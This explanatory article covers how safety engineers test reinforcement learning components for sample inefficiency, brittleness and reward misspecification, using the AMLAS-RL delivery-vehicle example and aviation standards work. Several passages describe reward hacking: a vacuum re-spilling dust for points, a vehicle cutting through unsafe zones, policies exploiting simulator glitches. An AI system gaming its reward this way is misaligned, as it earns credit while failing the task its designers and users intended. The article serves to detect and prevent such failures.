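# Testing reinforcement learning components for sample inefficiency, brittleness and reward misspecification in safety assurance

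## What are the three limitations, and why test for each by name?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error, with a numerical reward measuring its success. Engineers use it when the right decisions are hard to specify in advance, such as where a legged robot should place its feet or how a vehicle should steer round obstacles that move from day to day. An RL component is a part of a larger system, such as a vehicle's navigation controller, that makes decisions learned in this way. Such components have three well-known limitations. They need a lot of experience before they behave acceptably (sample inefficiency). They can fail after small changes to their training or to the conditions in which they later operate (brittleness). They also learn to maximise the reward as written, even where it differs from what the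 designers wanted (reward misspecification).

### From trial and error to a policy

A robot vacuum cleaner can use reinforcement learning to learn its job instead of following a programmed route. Several times a second, it receives an observation (the readings of its bump and dust sensors), takes an action (a speed for each wheel) and receives a reward (say, one point for each gram of dust and minus five for each knock against the furniture). The action changes the room slightly, a new observation arrives, and the cycle repeats. One cleaning, from leaving the dock to returning to it, is an episode, which engineers also call a trial in testing. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. At first its choices are close to random, but over thousands of cleanings, training shifts it towards actions that tend to be followed by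 high returns.

Chance affects this process in two places. The first is training, where a random seed, a number that fixes a computer's sequence of pseudo-random choices, determines the starting values of the policy's neural network and the exploratory moves it tries. In *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a training toolkit for the Gazebo robot simulator, five training runs with the same seed on a hovering task produced policies with identical parameters. With different seeds, the final return averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27.

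The second place is the test, because no two cleanings are alike. The average return over a hundred cleanings only estimates the long-run average, so testers report a confidence interval around it. If they repeated the whole test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true average. The interval shows how precisely testers know the average, not how much single cleanings or separately trained policies differ from one another.

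Formally, the task is a Markov decision process: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return,

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Safety has no term of its own in this formula. As Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, point out, standard RL maximises expected return and does not by itself account for the safety of the decisions along the way.

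### A recommendation without a test plan

Safety engineers assess such a component with tools that are older than RL. They build an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. That setting includes the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system has to work. For the vacuum cleaner, this might be dry indoor floors without stairs. Engineers also often plan the work along the V-model, a standard diagram of an engineering project. Its left arm runs down from requirements to detailed design, and its right arm runs up through integration and testing to operation, so that each level of testing corresponds to a level of specification.

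*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) sorts published techniques for assuring autonomous vehicles along this V. Development covers methods that make learning itself safer, acquisition covers methods that measure a finished system, and sustainment covers methods that monitor a fielded one. The paper is for people who decide whether to buy such a system, and it aims to leave existing engineering processes largely intact. Its passage on RL lists the limitations above and a related one, goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions although its training reward was correct. It recommends that the assurance process explicitly consider these limitations "and corresponding tests for each".

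Ellis and colleagues call their mapping preliminary, and on this point it is, because they identify the need for those tests but don't design any. Their treatment of test and evaluation covers standards, software testing, automated searches for failure scenarios and metrics for machine learning. The only item specific to RL is a reference to statistics by Chan and colleagues for measuring the variability and risk of RL algorithms during and after training.

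It still makes sense to test for each limitation separately, because they are faults in different parts of the system. Sample inefficiency is a fault in the training procedure, while misspecification is a fault in the reward function, which exists before training starts. Brittleness can be a fault in either the training procedure or the finished policy. A tester who examines only the finished policy, under the conditions it was trained in and scored by its own reward, can miss all three.

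### What each limitation means, and the hazard behind it

A simulated delivery vehicle makes the hazards easier to see. Imrie and colleagues use it to illustrate AMLAS-RL, their method for building assurance arguments. The vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out, spend little time in unsafe zones and avoid hitting obstacles. All starting positions are random.

**Sample inefficiency** is the need for very large amounts of interaction before a policy behaves acceptably. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play the video game Breakout for 10 million steps, a modest number by the standards of the field. This took 0.3 days in simulation and 19.1 days on a physical rig, where a camera recorded a screen and an emulated keyboard pressed the keys, because neither the game nor the keys could go faster than real time. Training on real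 equipment can also cause damage. The paper describes a power grid in which a learning agent toggles several breakers in quick succession, without accounting for the delays in real equipment, and causes a short circuit and perhaps a fire.

A less visible hazard is that training stops early because money or time runs out. *SoK* (2026), a review of RL in cybersecurity, warns that stopping too early often leads to inconsistent and unpredictable behaviour after deployment. A delivery vehicle with too little training may well drive properly in ordinary layouts. But its training may have included only a handful of layouts in which the goal lies just behind the obstacle, with an unsafe zone on either side, because these are rare among random starting positions.

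**Brittleness** has two meanings in this literature, and Ellis and colleagues use both. When they say that RL solutions are often brittle, they mean brittle in learning, and they cite *Soft Actor-Critic*, in which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) complain of "brittle convergence properties" that force engineers into meticulous tuning. A page earlier, discussing machine learning in general, Ellis and colleagues call finished models brittle to perturbations of their input, such as sensor noise or a deliberate attack. Safety engineers usually have this second meaning in mind. Its opposite is robustness, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines as reliable performance under model uncertainty or adversarial perturbations.

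Training brittleness means that small changes in seed or settings produce large differences in the learned result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a common algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Settings can matter even more. On a hopping task, another algorithm reached a return of about 2,790 with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one.

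Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) still found this problem in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they ran 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. PPO, a widely used algorithm, failed in 30% of its runs on one task, swinging up a pendulum. This matters for safety even though a vehicle carries only one policy and engineers can discard the failed runs. They will retrain the policy after a software update or a new sensor, and the old policy's test results do not carry over to the new one.

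Policy brittleness means that a trained policy fails when conditions differ slightly from those in training. The robotics review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) lists changes in wear, load and surroundings as typical, and notes that even small modelling errors or delays can make a policy unstable on real hardware. On the delivery vehicle, a range sensor could read a few centimetres too long, so that the obstacle is nearer than the policy's input indicates.

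Neither kind of brittleness implies the other. Training with a hundred different seeds might produce vehicles that all drive equally well on a dry floor and all skid on a wet one. Alternatively, ninety of the seeds might fail outright while the other ten produce policies that cope with both floors.

**Reward misspecification** is a mismatch between the reward function as written and what its designers wanted. It leads to reward exploitation, or reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward while failing the intended task. The vacuum cleaner above gets a point for each gram of dust it picks up, so it can earn more points by emptying its bin onto the carpet and picking up the same dust again. If a delivery vehicle's reward function penalises time in unsafe zones too lightly, the vehicle will drive straight through them, arriving early with a good score but damaging the goods.

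### How one limitation leads to another

Few teams will train on real hardware when a run takes 19.1 days, especially if failed attempts can hurt someone, so they train in simulation instead. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two gaps that are often confused. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The performance gap is the difference between what one policy achieves in each, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is its expected return. No simulator closes the reality gap completely, but a robust policy can still keep the performance gap small. In one of the paper's examples, simulators rarely model how a battery's voltage drops under load, so a policy may rely on wheel torque that the real motor cannot deliver.

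The Breakout experiment shows how large a performance gap can get between simulation and hardware. Zhou and colleagues scored play on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is an average human player. The agent trained in the simulator scored 11.6 in simulation and about 0.02 on the physical rig. An agent trained on the rig from the start reached 0.49, so the physical game was playable, and the first agent failed because the simulated game was too different. The experiment covered one game and one algorithm, with one training run per system, so the size of the drop is not a reliable estimate for other machines. However, *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed RL should keep learning, reports that policies trained purely in simulation often fail on physical robots, partly because of differences in images, sensor timing and delays.

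Simulation also gives a policy new ways to earn reward without doing the task. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may perform superbly in simulation by exploiting modelling inaccuracies and odd corner cases. If the delivery vehicle's simulator lets a wheel clip the edge of the obstacle without registering a collision, the fastest route may run through that edge. A vehicle that took this route on a real floor would crash, and an investigator who saw only the crash could easily attribute it to brittleness.

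A second chain starts from sparse rewards. In *Beyond Value* (2022), Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues apply their testing method in a strategy game where the reward is zero at every decision until the end of a match of up to twenty minutes, and then one for a win. A learner gets very little information from each episode under such a reward, so it needs many episodes. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* lists reward shaping among the remedies, in which designers add points for intermediate progress. A delivery vehicle might earn a point for every step that brings it nearer the goal. If it loses nothing for moving away again, it can collect points indefinitely by driving back and forth. Each added term is another chance to make an error, and Ellis and colleagues observe more generally that rewards written by hand are hard to get right and that the errors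 lead to reward hacking.

Sample inefficiency also makes training brittleness harder to detect, because the obvious check is to retrain with other seeds. Ten runs on the Breakout rig, one after another, would take 191 days, and the hundred runs that Tanaka and Mahmood used for each task would take over five years.

### Why a high average return reveals none of them

Most evaluations of RL still rely on one number, the average return over a set of test episodes. Lam and colleagues object that this number gives little insight into how an agent behaves. Suppose a delivery earns 100 points and a collision loses 100. A vehicle that takes a slow route and earns 90 points on every trip has the same average return as one that earns the full 100 on 95 trips out of 100 and crashes on the other five.

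The average is also a poor sign of sufficient training. It doesn't show how many episodes the policy needed or which situations it met during training. Situations missing from training lower the average only if they happen to appear in the test episodes.

Averaging over seeds hides training brittleness in a similar way. On the pendulum task, Tanaka and Mahmood found that the runs fell into two clusters and that the average curve matched no single run. Error bars do not solve this problem. The standard error shrinks as the number of runs grows, however far apart the runs are, and on this task even the wider band of one standard deviation around the mean excluded the cluster of failed runs.

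The average score misses policy brittleness because test episodes usually come from the same simulator as the training. The Breakout agent's average of 11.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 12.0. That is a precise estimate of how one agent plays in one simulator, but it did not indicate the 0.02.

When the reward is misspecified, a high return can be a symptom of the problem. The return is a sum of rewards, so a policy that exploits an error in their definition scores higher, and running more test episodes only measures the wrong quantity more precisely. To detect the error, a tester needs a safety requirement, a testable statement of what the component must or must not do, set independently of the reward. For the delivery vehicle, that means counting collisions and timesteps in unsafe zones, regardless of the return.

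## Where do the tests fit in a safety assurance process?

A test result supports a safety claim only if engineers decided beforehand what the component must achieve and under which conditions. AMLAS-RL, the source of the delivery vehicle example, sets out an order for making these decisions. It adapts AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), an earlier method for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the correct answers, such as photographs with the pedestrians marked.

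At each of the method's six stages, engineers gather evidence and use it to fill in a template argument, which then goes into the assurance case. Imrie and colleagues list the main inputs and outputs as follows.

| Stage | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its operating environment and the RL component | Safety requirements for the RL component |
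| 2. Safety requirements | Safety requirements for the component | The same requirements in a form that RL engineers can build and test against |
| 3. Data management | RL safety requirements | Data requirements and their justification; training plan; internal test plan; verification plan |
| 4. Model learning | RL safety requirements; training plan; internal test plan | Trained policy; development log; internal test results |
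| 5. Model verification | RL safety requirements; verification plan; trained policy | Verification results and log |
| 6. Model deployment | Trained policy; system safety requirements; descriptions of the system and its environment; operational scenarios | Integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour |

If the component fails a requirement, the team returns to an earlier stage and keeps the documents and findings from the first pass.

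### From hazards to requirements

Safety scoping starts from the system as a whole. The delivery vehicle has two driven wheels, and at each timestep the policy sets a speed between −1 and 1 for each. Sixteen range sensors spaced evenly around the vehicle detect the goal, sixteen more detect unsafe zones and another sixteen detect obstacles. The environment contains eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep whatever it does, so it has 250 timesteps to reach the goal.

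From domain knowledge, the team in the example sets a minimum success rate of 60%. It then carries out a HAZOP, a structured review in which engineers ask how each part of a system could deviate from its intended behaviour. The review finds that a total of around 20 timesteps in unsafe zones puts the goods at substantial risk. Collisions matter for people too, because a damaged vehicle endangers the operators who go out to recover it. Three safety requirements follow:

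- **SR1:** The vehicle reaches its destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- **SR2:** The vehicle spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
- **SR3:** The probability that the vehicle collides with the obstacle on a mission is at most 0.1.

These limits are lenient, but the vehicle is only an illustration. Their exact wording matters more for testing. SR2, for example, applies to every mission, so an average of 15 timesteps doesn't show that the vehicle meets it.

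In Stage 2, engineers translate the system's requirements into requirements for the component. For an object detector, "do not hit pedestrians" might become a maximum rate of missed detections. This kind of translation rarely works for an RL component, because its individual decisions have no known correct answers. Turning left half a metre from the obstacle may be safe or dangerous, depending on the next ten moves. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend judging whole sequences of steps, which makes the component's requirements similar to the system's. In the example, the policy controls the whole vehicle, so SR1 to SR3 need no translation. If it controlled only the steering, engineers would have to work out how much of each requirement the steering could guarantee.

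Stage 2 thus supplies the test oracle, which a tester uses to decide whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong. The team also marks SR2 and SR3 as violations that may conflict with the task, so engineers who later write the reward function know they must balance speed against safety. They can do this with penalties in the reward or with a separate cost function for violations.

### Three plans instead of datasets

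The largest change from the original AMLAS is in Stage 3. In supervised learning, a team can collect its examples in advance and divide them into sets for training, testing and verification. This is not possible for an RL component, because its actions influence what it experiences. An untrained vehicle, for example, may spend a whole episode near its starting point and never sense the goal at close range. Engineers can still specify the procedure that generates the experience, so they write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead.

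AMLAS has four criteria for data, which Imrie and colleagues apply to the procedure that generates the data, usually a simulator. Relevance means the simulated sensor readings match those of the deployed system. Accuracy means the simulator reproduces real dynamics, and completeness means it covers the operating environment. Balance depends on the training plan, which should encourage the policy to explore and to revisit situations where appropriate.

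The **training plan** for the vehicle specifies the Safety-Gymnasium simulator, with every object placed at random in each episode. An episode ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits the obstacle or has driven for 500 timesteps. This time limit is twice what the vehicle's energy would allow in service, which gives the policy more chance to explore. The developers begin with 500 episodes, based on their experience. For each one they record the total reward, whether the vehicle reached the goal and how long it took, any collision, and the time spent in unsafe zones. They need the measures other than reward because Imrie and colleagues warn that developers should assume the reward indicates little beyond whether the policy is still learning.

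Imrie and colleagues assume that Safety-Gymnasium captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly, which they can do because their vehicle exists only in simulation. A physical vehicle would also require evidence that the simulator is accurate. They plan to address this by training a wheeled robot called Husky in simulation and then deploying it in the real world.

The **internal test plan** consists of 1,000 trials, again with random positions. These trials also end when the vehicle runs out of energy. Developers compare the average results with the requirements and use them to choose between candidate policies.

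An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers have no access to it while they build the system. Developers will adjust the reward and training settings until their internal tests pass, and by then the vehicle may be better suited to those tests than to its job. If they also knew the verification scenarios, they could train for them, and verification would only show that the vehicle can handle situations it was trained on.

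The verifiers run 500 trials with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle starts between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. They also run 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, a discrete-time Markov chain. Each state in the model records the mission status, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and to the unsafe zones. The verifiers use the trials to estimate the probability of moving from each state to the next. They then apply model checking, using a program called PRISM to calculate the chances of reaching the goal and of colliding, as well as the expected time in unsafe zones.

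The calculation is exact for the model, but the model is based on sampled trials and leaves out most of what the sensors detect. Imrie and colleagues advise teams to check whether a model this simplified still captures the important parts of the system. They also consider the model worth building even if it cannot show whether the system complies, because it can reveal habits such as driving close to objects.

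The oracle also needs checking, as their own formulas show. In the definition of the model's states, code 2 stands for a collision and code 3 for arrival at the goal, but the formulas for the requirements swap these codes. Read literally, they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of its missions. The published results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a slip in the text. In a real project, the same slip in the test software could let a dangerous vehicle pass.

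### How the delivery vehicle performed

In Stage 4, the developers wrote a reward function that adds points for progress towards the goal and deducts points for collisions and unsafe zones. They trained the policy with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm for continuous actions such as wheel speeds. One neural network sets the speeds from the 48 sensor readings, and a second estimates the future reward. During training, the number of successful missions kept rising, while collisions rose much more slowly. The policy then passed its internal tests and went to the verifiers.

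| Measure | Internal tests (1,000 trials) | General verification (500 trials) | Starts near the obstacle (250 trials) | Model checking (model built from 5,000 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal with energy left (SR1: at least 60%) | 60.2% | 60.8% | **57.6%** | 60.4% |
| Mean timesteps in unsafe zones (SR2: at most 20) | 15.94 | 15.51 | **23.48** | 17.52 |
| Collided with obstacle (SR3: at most 10%) | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
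| Mean energy left after a success | 161 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The bold figures miss their limits. (The internal collision rate must contain a small error, since 1,000 trials cannot produce 7.56%.)

With random starting positions, the vehicle met SR1 by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The internal results also show a problem that none of the three requirements covers. About 60% of missions reached the goal and 8% ended in a collision, so the remaining 32% or so ran out of energy. Successful missions took only 89 of the available 250 timesteps on average. Slow driving alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so many of the failed vehicles were probably stuck or circling. A developer who looked only at the average time of successful missions would miss these failures.

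Near the obstacle, the vehicle reached the goal in 144 of 250 trials, six short of the required 60%. This small shortfall is less striking than the longer time the vehicle spent in unsafe zones. Collisions stayed below their limit. The trials were meant to test the vehicle's behaviour around the obstacle but mainly exposed a weakness around the unsafe zones, which Imrie and colleagues do not explain. They conclude that the vehicle cannot satisfy SR1 and SR2 in this situation and advise returning to Stage 3 to reconsider all three plans.

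The vehicle therefore never reached Stage 6, in which engineers integrate the policy into the full system, and the paper only outlines that stage. The tests would cover the whole delivery, including the tasks before and after the drive, and check whether the goods arrive undamaged. The log of erroneous behaviour would hold sequences of states, because the decision that causes a crash may come many steps earlier. If the team could use the log to trace the crashes to particular decisions, it might add a shield, a separate program that replaces a dangerous action with one known to be safe.

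### Which test belongs at which stage

The vehicle's tests cover only some of the limitations that Ellis and colleagues want assurance processes to address. Imrie and colleagues report results for one trained vehicle, so their results do not measure training brittleness. Their verification trials vary the starting positions but leave the sensors, wheels and floor unchanged, so the trials only partly test policy brittleness. Imrie and colleagues write that scenarios able to reveal reward exploitation "would be of substantial benefit", but they do not run any.

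The table below assigns a test for each limitation to a stage. It synthesizes the two works and does not appear in either.

| Limitation | Claim | Test and its stage | Evidence | Stage to return to on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample inefficiency | Training lasted long enough and included rare situations | Stage 4: track violations as well as return; count how often rare layouts occurred | Learning curves and counts in the development log | Stage 3, to change the training plan |
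| Training brittleness | Retraining under the same plan produces another acceptable policy | Stage 4: train with many seeds and run the internal tests on every policy | Share of failed runs; differences between runs | Stage 4, to change the algorithm or its settings |
| Policy brittleness | The policy meets its requirements throughout the operating domain | Stage 5: difficult starts, sensor errors, altered wheels and floors. Stage 6: repeat on the real system | Separate results for each condition | Stage 3, to widen training; Stage 1, if the operating domain is too broad |
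| Reward misspecification, before training | The reward function scores safe missions above unsafe ones | Stage 4: score handmade examples of good and bad missions | Scores in the development log | Stage 4, to rewrite the reward; Stage 2, if a requirement is missing |
| Reward misspecification, after training (reward exploitation) | Missions with a high return also meet the requirements | Stage 5: offer shortcuts to reward; compare return with violations. Stage 6: examine the log of erroneous behaviour | High-return missions that violate a requirement | Stage 4, to rewrite the reward; Stage 2, if a requirement is missing |
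| Goal misgeneralisation | The policy pursues the goal itself, not something that accompanied it in training | Stage 5: separate the goal from such features | Missions in which the vehicle competently drives to the wrong place | Stage 3, to vary the training layouts |

Stage 4 starts with the handmade missions because they can expose a bad reward function before the team does any training. The result also affects Stage 3, because the reward influences where a policy explores and therefore which situations it experiences. Imrie and colleagues name this overlap between the two stages as a subject for future work. A team that rewrites the reward should count the rare layouts again, because the new policy may explore different places.

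The last column assumes that the team knows why a test failed, and often it won't. For example, the delivery vehicle may have had trouble near the obstacle because random placement produced only a few starts there in 500 training episodes. In that case the training plan is at fault, and returning to Stage 3 is right. But the penalty for unsafe zones may also be too small, and new training plans would not change it because the reward function belongs to Stage 4.

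Counting how often the vehicle started near the obstacle during training would help to decide between these explanations. If it often started there and still lingered in the zones, the reward would be the more likely cause. The training plan's list of measurements doesn't include starting positions, so the developers would have to add them.

A return to Stage 3 also weakens the verifiers' independence. Once the developers learn why the vehicle failed, they can and should include starts near the obstacle in its training. The same 250 trials will then show whether the repair worked, but they will no longer test the vehicle on something its developers didn't expect, so the verifiers need new difficult scenarios for the second pass.

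The tests miss some failures because no requirement forbids them. Imrie and colleagues mention a vehicle that maximises its reward by always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. It could still satisfy SR1, SR2 and SR3 on every trial. To catch this behaviour, someone has to watch the vehicle drive, recognise the hazard and return to Stage 2 to write a new requirement.

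### When the component keeps learning

The AMLAS-RL tests apply to a finished policy. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, consider a system that continues to learn in service. They set out its safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the claims and evidence beneath it. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe in its environment, and four others support it:

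- The system's current configuration is safe.
- When the system changes its behaviour in response to a reward or a penalty, it introduces no new hazard.
- If it cannot change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state, in which the system usually has limited functions, is itself safe.

Verification results like those from Stage 5 support the claim about the current configuration but not the claim about later changes, because they do not carry over to a changed policy. To support the second claim, engineers would have to repeat the trials after each update, or limit what the system could learn and show that no policy within those limits is dangerous. The shield that Imrie and colleagues suggest for Stage 6 comes closer to supporting the fail-safe claims, since it takes over when the policy makes a dangerous choice.

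Bragg and Habli also want such systems to monitor leading indicators, which are warning signs that appear before an accident. For the delivery vehicle, one might be a gradual rise in the time spent in unsafe zones. They concede that engineers must understand how the system behaves to define good indicators, and that engineers often lack this understanding when the policy is learned.

They leave the verification evidence for these claims out of scope, so their argument identifies what engineers must show but doesn't supply the tests. AMLAS-RL supplies a process for producing evidence but offers less guidance on learning after deployment. A team with a continuously learning component would need both the argument and the process.

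Bragg and Habli point out that if engineers prevent a system from ever doing anything wrong during learning, it may fail to learn which course of action is safest, so excessive constraints can reduce overall safety. They suggest using a simulated environment, where mistakes harm nobody, though they note that it will differ from the real one. The delivery vehicle learned this way, and could hit the obstacle during training, receive a penalty and start another episode.

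### What aviation bodies ask for

Aviation is a useful case for judging how far such processes have entered official practice, because manufacturers must show regulators that their products comply with safety rules. Standards bodies write documents that can serve as a means of compliance, an accepted way of showing this, but none is ready for RL.

The nearest candidate is a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems from SAE International (as ARP6983) and its European counterpart EUROCAE (as ED-324). According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, the first issue will cover only supervised learning models that do not continue to learn in operation, which the aviation news service The Air Current describes as frozen models. The first issue also goes no higher than development assurance level C, the middle of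 five levels of rigour, so manufacturers could not use it for functions whose failure might be catastrophic.

A frozen RL policy is still outside this scope, because it did not learn from labelled examples. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to include RL in a second issue. The first issue of ED-324 was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a separate document on RL, a gap analysis for the new standard, with a target date of 30 June 2027. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides, also gives the end of 2026 for ED-324. For road vehicles, it cites ISO/PAS 8800:2024, on safety and artificial intelligence.

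The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved slightly faster, though only in guidance. On 3 June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI and invited comments until 12 August. EASA's announcement (2026) lists RL among the techniques the new issue adds. The issue also extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent during operation. The paper is not binding, and a personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), quotes its statement that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

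EASA's proposed rules are narrower than its guidance. The agency published its first proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will extend the framework to RL later. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the agency was moving towards these domain-specific requirements.

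Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos of Delft University of Technology argue that existing regulation offers no adequate means of compliance for RL in air transport operations. They propose their own certification requirements, which they say must depart from guidelines that predate machine learning.

Developers can still learn from the questions regulators already ask about AI in general. In a paper for an Asia-Pacific conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) recommends asking whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. For the delivery vehicle, the 500 random trials would cover normal conditions and the 250 starts near the obstacle would cover edge cases, but the team has no evidence for abnormal conditions such as a faulty sensor. EASA also suggests asking how developers selected and labelled their datasets. An RL team has no labelled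 dataset, so its best answer would be the training plan, with evidence that the simulator matches the real environment.

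## How do you test whether training was sufficient and repeatable?

The delivery vehicle's developers chose to train it for 500 episodes based on their experience. Imrie and colleagues expect the team to watch its measurements and decide whether to train for longer, but give no rule for deciding.

An assurance case needs claims that a test could refute. Sample inefficiency gives rise to three of them:

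- The policy met its requirements within the planned amount of experience.
- It had stopped improving by the end of training.
- Its training included every part of the operating domain that matters for safety.

Training brittleness adds a claim about repetition: training again under the same plan produces another acceptable policy.

### Reaching a threshold within the budget

To test the claim about the budget, developers set a threshold based on the safety requirements before training, then count how much experience the policy needs to reach it. The vehicle's developers could freeze the policy every 25 episodes, run 100 trials without learning, and check the results against SR1, SR2 and SR3.

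They should count timesteps as well as episodes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes one learner that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode and another that finds the goal in 100. The explorer may be nearly perfect by the second episode, so it looks like a much faster learner when performance is plotted by episode, although it has used about a hundred times as much experience. The vehicle's episodes can last up to 500 timesteps, so its 500 episodes could contain as many as 250,000 decisions, or only 10,000 if it crashed after 20 timesteps every time.

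An episode's time limit also affects the scores. Patterson and colleagues trained one algorithm on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter limits made the average look better and the runs look more alike, because a stuck car lost fewer points before the episode ended. The vehicle's training limit is 500 timesteps, so its training log would record an arrival at timestep 400 as a success, although in service the vehicle would have run out of energy long before then. The threshold test therefore has to use the service limit of 250 timesteps.

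Frequent checks also make it more likely that the vehicle will reach the 60% target by chance. If its true success rate stays at 57%, a block of 100 trials will still show 60 or more successes about 30% of the time, so over 20 checks the vehicle is almost certain to appear to reach 60% at least once. Developers should confirm the result with new trials.

Researchers have made a similar mistake in published papers. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows 100,000 steps of practice, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 video games. Some papers reported the highest score during training instead of the final score, which changed the results by more than the real difference between the algorithms.

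### Learning curves and changed budgets

A learning curve plots performance against experience. Patterson and colleagues treat a rising curve as early learning and a curve that has been flat for many steps as final performance. They suggest training for longer to check whether the curve really levels off.

Each of the vehicle's requirements needs its own curve, because the return can settle while a safety measure is still changing. Its reward function deducts 10 points for a collision and 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone. If the vehicle's time in the zones doubled from 15 timesteps to 30, it would break SR2 but lose only 1.5 more points, which normal variation in the return could easily hide.

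Imrie and colleagues plot successes and collisions as running totals. A running total can never fall, and it keeps climbing at a steady rate after the policy has stopped learning. Developers should plot the success rate over, say, the latest 50 episodes to see whether the policy is still improving.

For a training budget of 500 episodes, a stronger test is for the developers to train new policies for 250, 500 and 1,000 episodes, with several seeds each, and run the same internal tests on all of them. If the policies trained for 1,000 episodes are clearly better than those trained for 500, the original budget was too small. If those trained for 250 do as well as those trained for 500, the budget has some margin. The developers have to train each policy from scratch, because many training programs reduce exploration on a schedule tied to the planned length. A policy taken halfway through a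 500-episode run has therefore explored differently from one trained for 250.

Performance might also level off below the requirement at all three budgets. Ellis and colleagues describe two kinds of uncertainty that help explain this. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as the outcome of a fair coin toss, remains however much data a team collects. If some random layouts put the goal too far away to reach with 250 units of energy, no amount of training will make the vehicle succeed in them. The team would then have to change the energy supply or the operating domain.

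### Coverage and unsafe events

A flat curve gives little information about situations that training never included. Imrie and colleagues want training to explore the possible combinations of states and actions effectively, but they don't specify how to measure this. Training cannot cover every combination. Even if developers sorted each of the 48 sensor readings into just "near" and "far", there would be about 281 trillion combinations of readings, and training lasts at most 250,000 timesteps.

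Developers can instead build a coarse grid from the features that the requirements mention: distance to the obstacle, distance to the nearest unsafe zone, and remaining energy. For each cell, they count how often the vehicle visited and which actions it tried. If it visited a cell a thousand times but always drove straight ahead, it could not learn what turning would do there. Developers should count visits late in training separately, because the early ones came from a policy that was still close to random.

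Developers should count rare layouts separately, because a coarse grid can miss them. If random placement produces a certain layout on average once in 100 episodes, 500 episodes will include about five examples, and the chance of getting none is under 1%. If it produces the layout on average once in 500 episodes, the chance of getting none is 37%. Even a high count shows only that the policy had the opportunity to learn, so developers should also check the policy's success rate in those layouts.

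The last item to count is unsafe events during training. These are a normal part of learning in simulation, but they matter more if training continues on a real vehicle. Imrie and colleagues expect some policies to need this fine-tuning, and they also apply their data criteria to the physical set-up. Before allowing training on a real vehicle, a team could require a low collision rate, with no sudden increases, over the last part of simulated training.

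### Measuring whether training is repeatable

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) provides measures for relapses within a run, differences between runs, and differences between trials of a finished policy. For each, it measures dispersion (how widely typical results spread) and risk (how bad the worst results are).

| Compared results | Dispersion | Risk |
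|---|---|---|
| Successive scores within one training run | Interquartile range of the changes from one score to the next, within a moving window | Average of the worst drops between two evaluations (short-term); average of the worst drops below the best earlier score (long-term) |
| Different training runs | Interquartile range across runs, after smoothing each curve | Average final score of the worst runs |
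| Trials of one finished policy | Interquartile range across trials | Average score of the worst trials |

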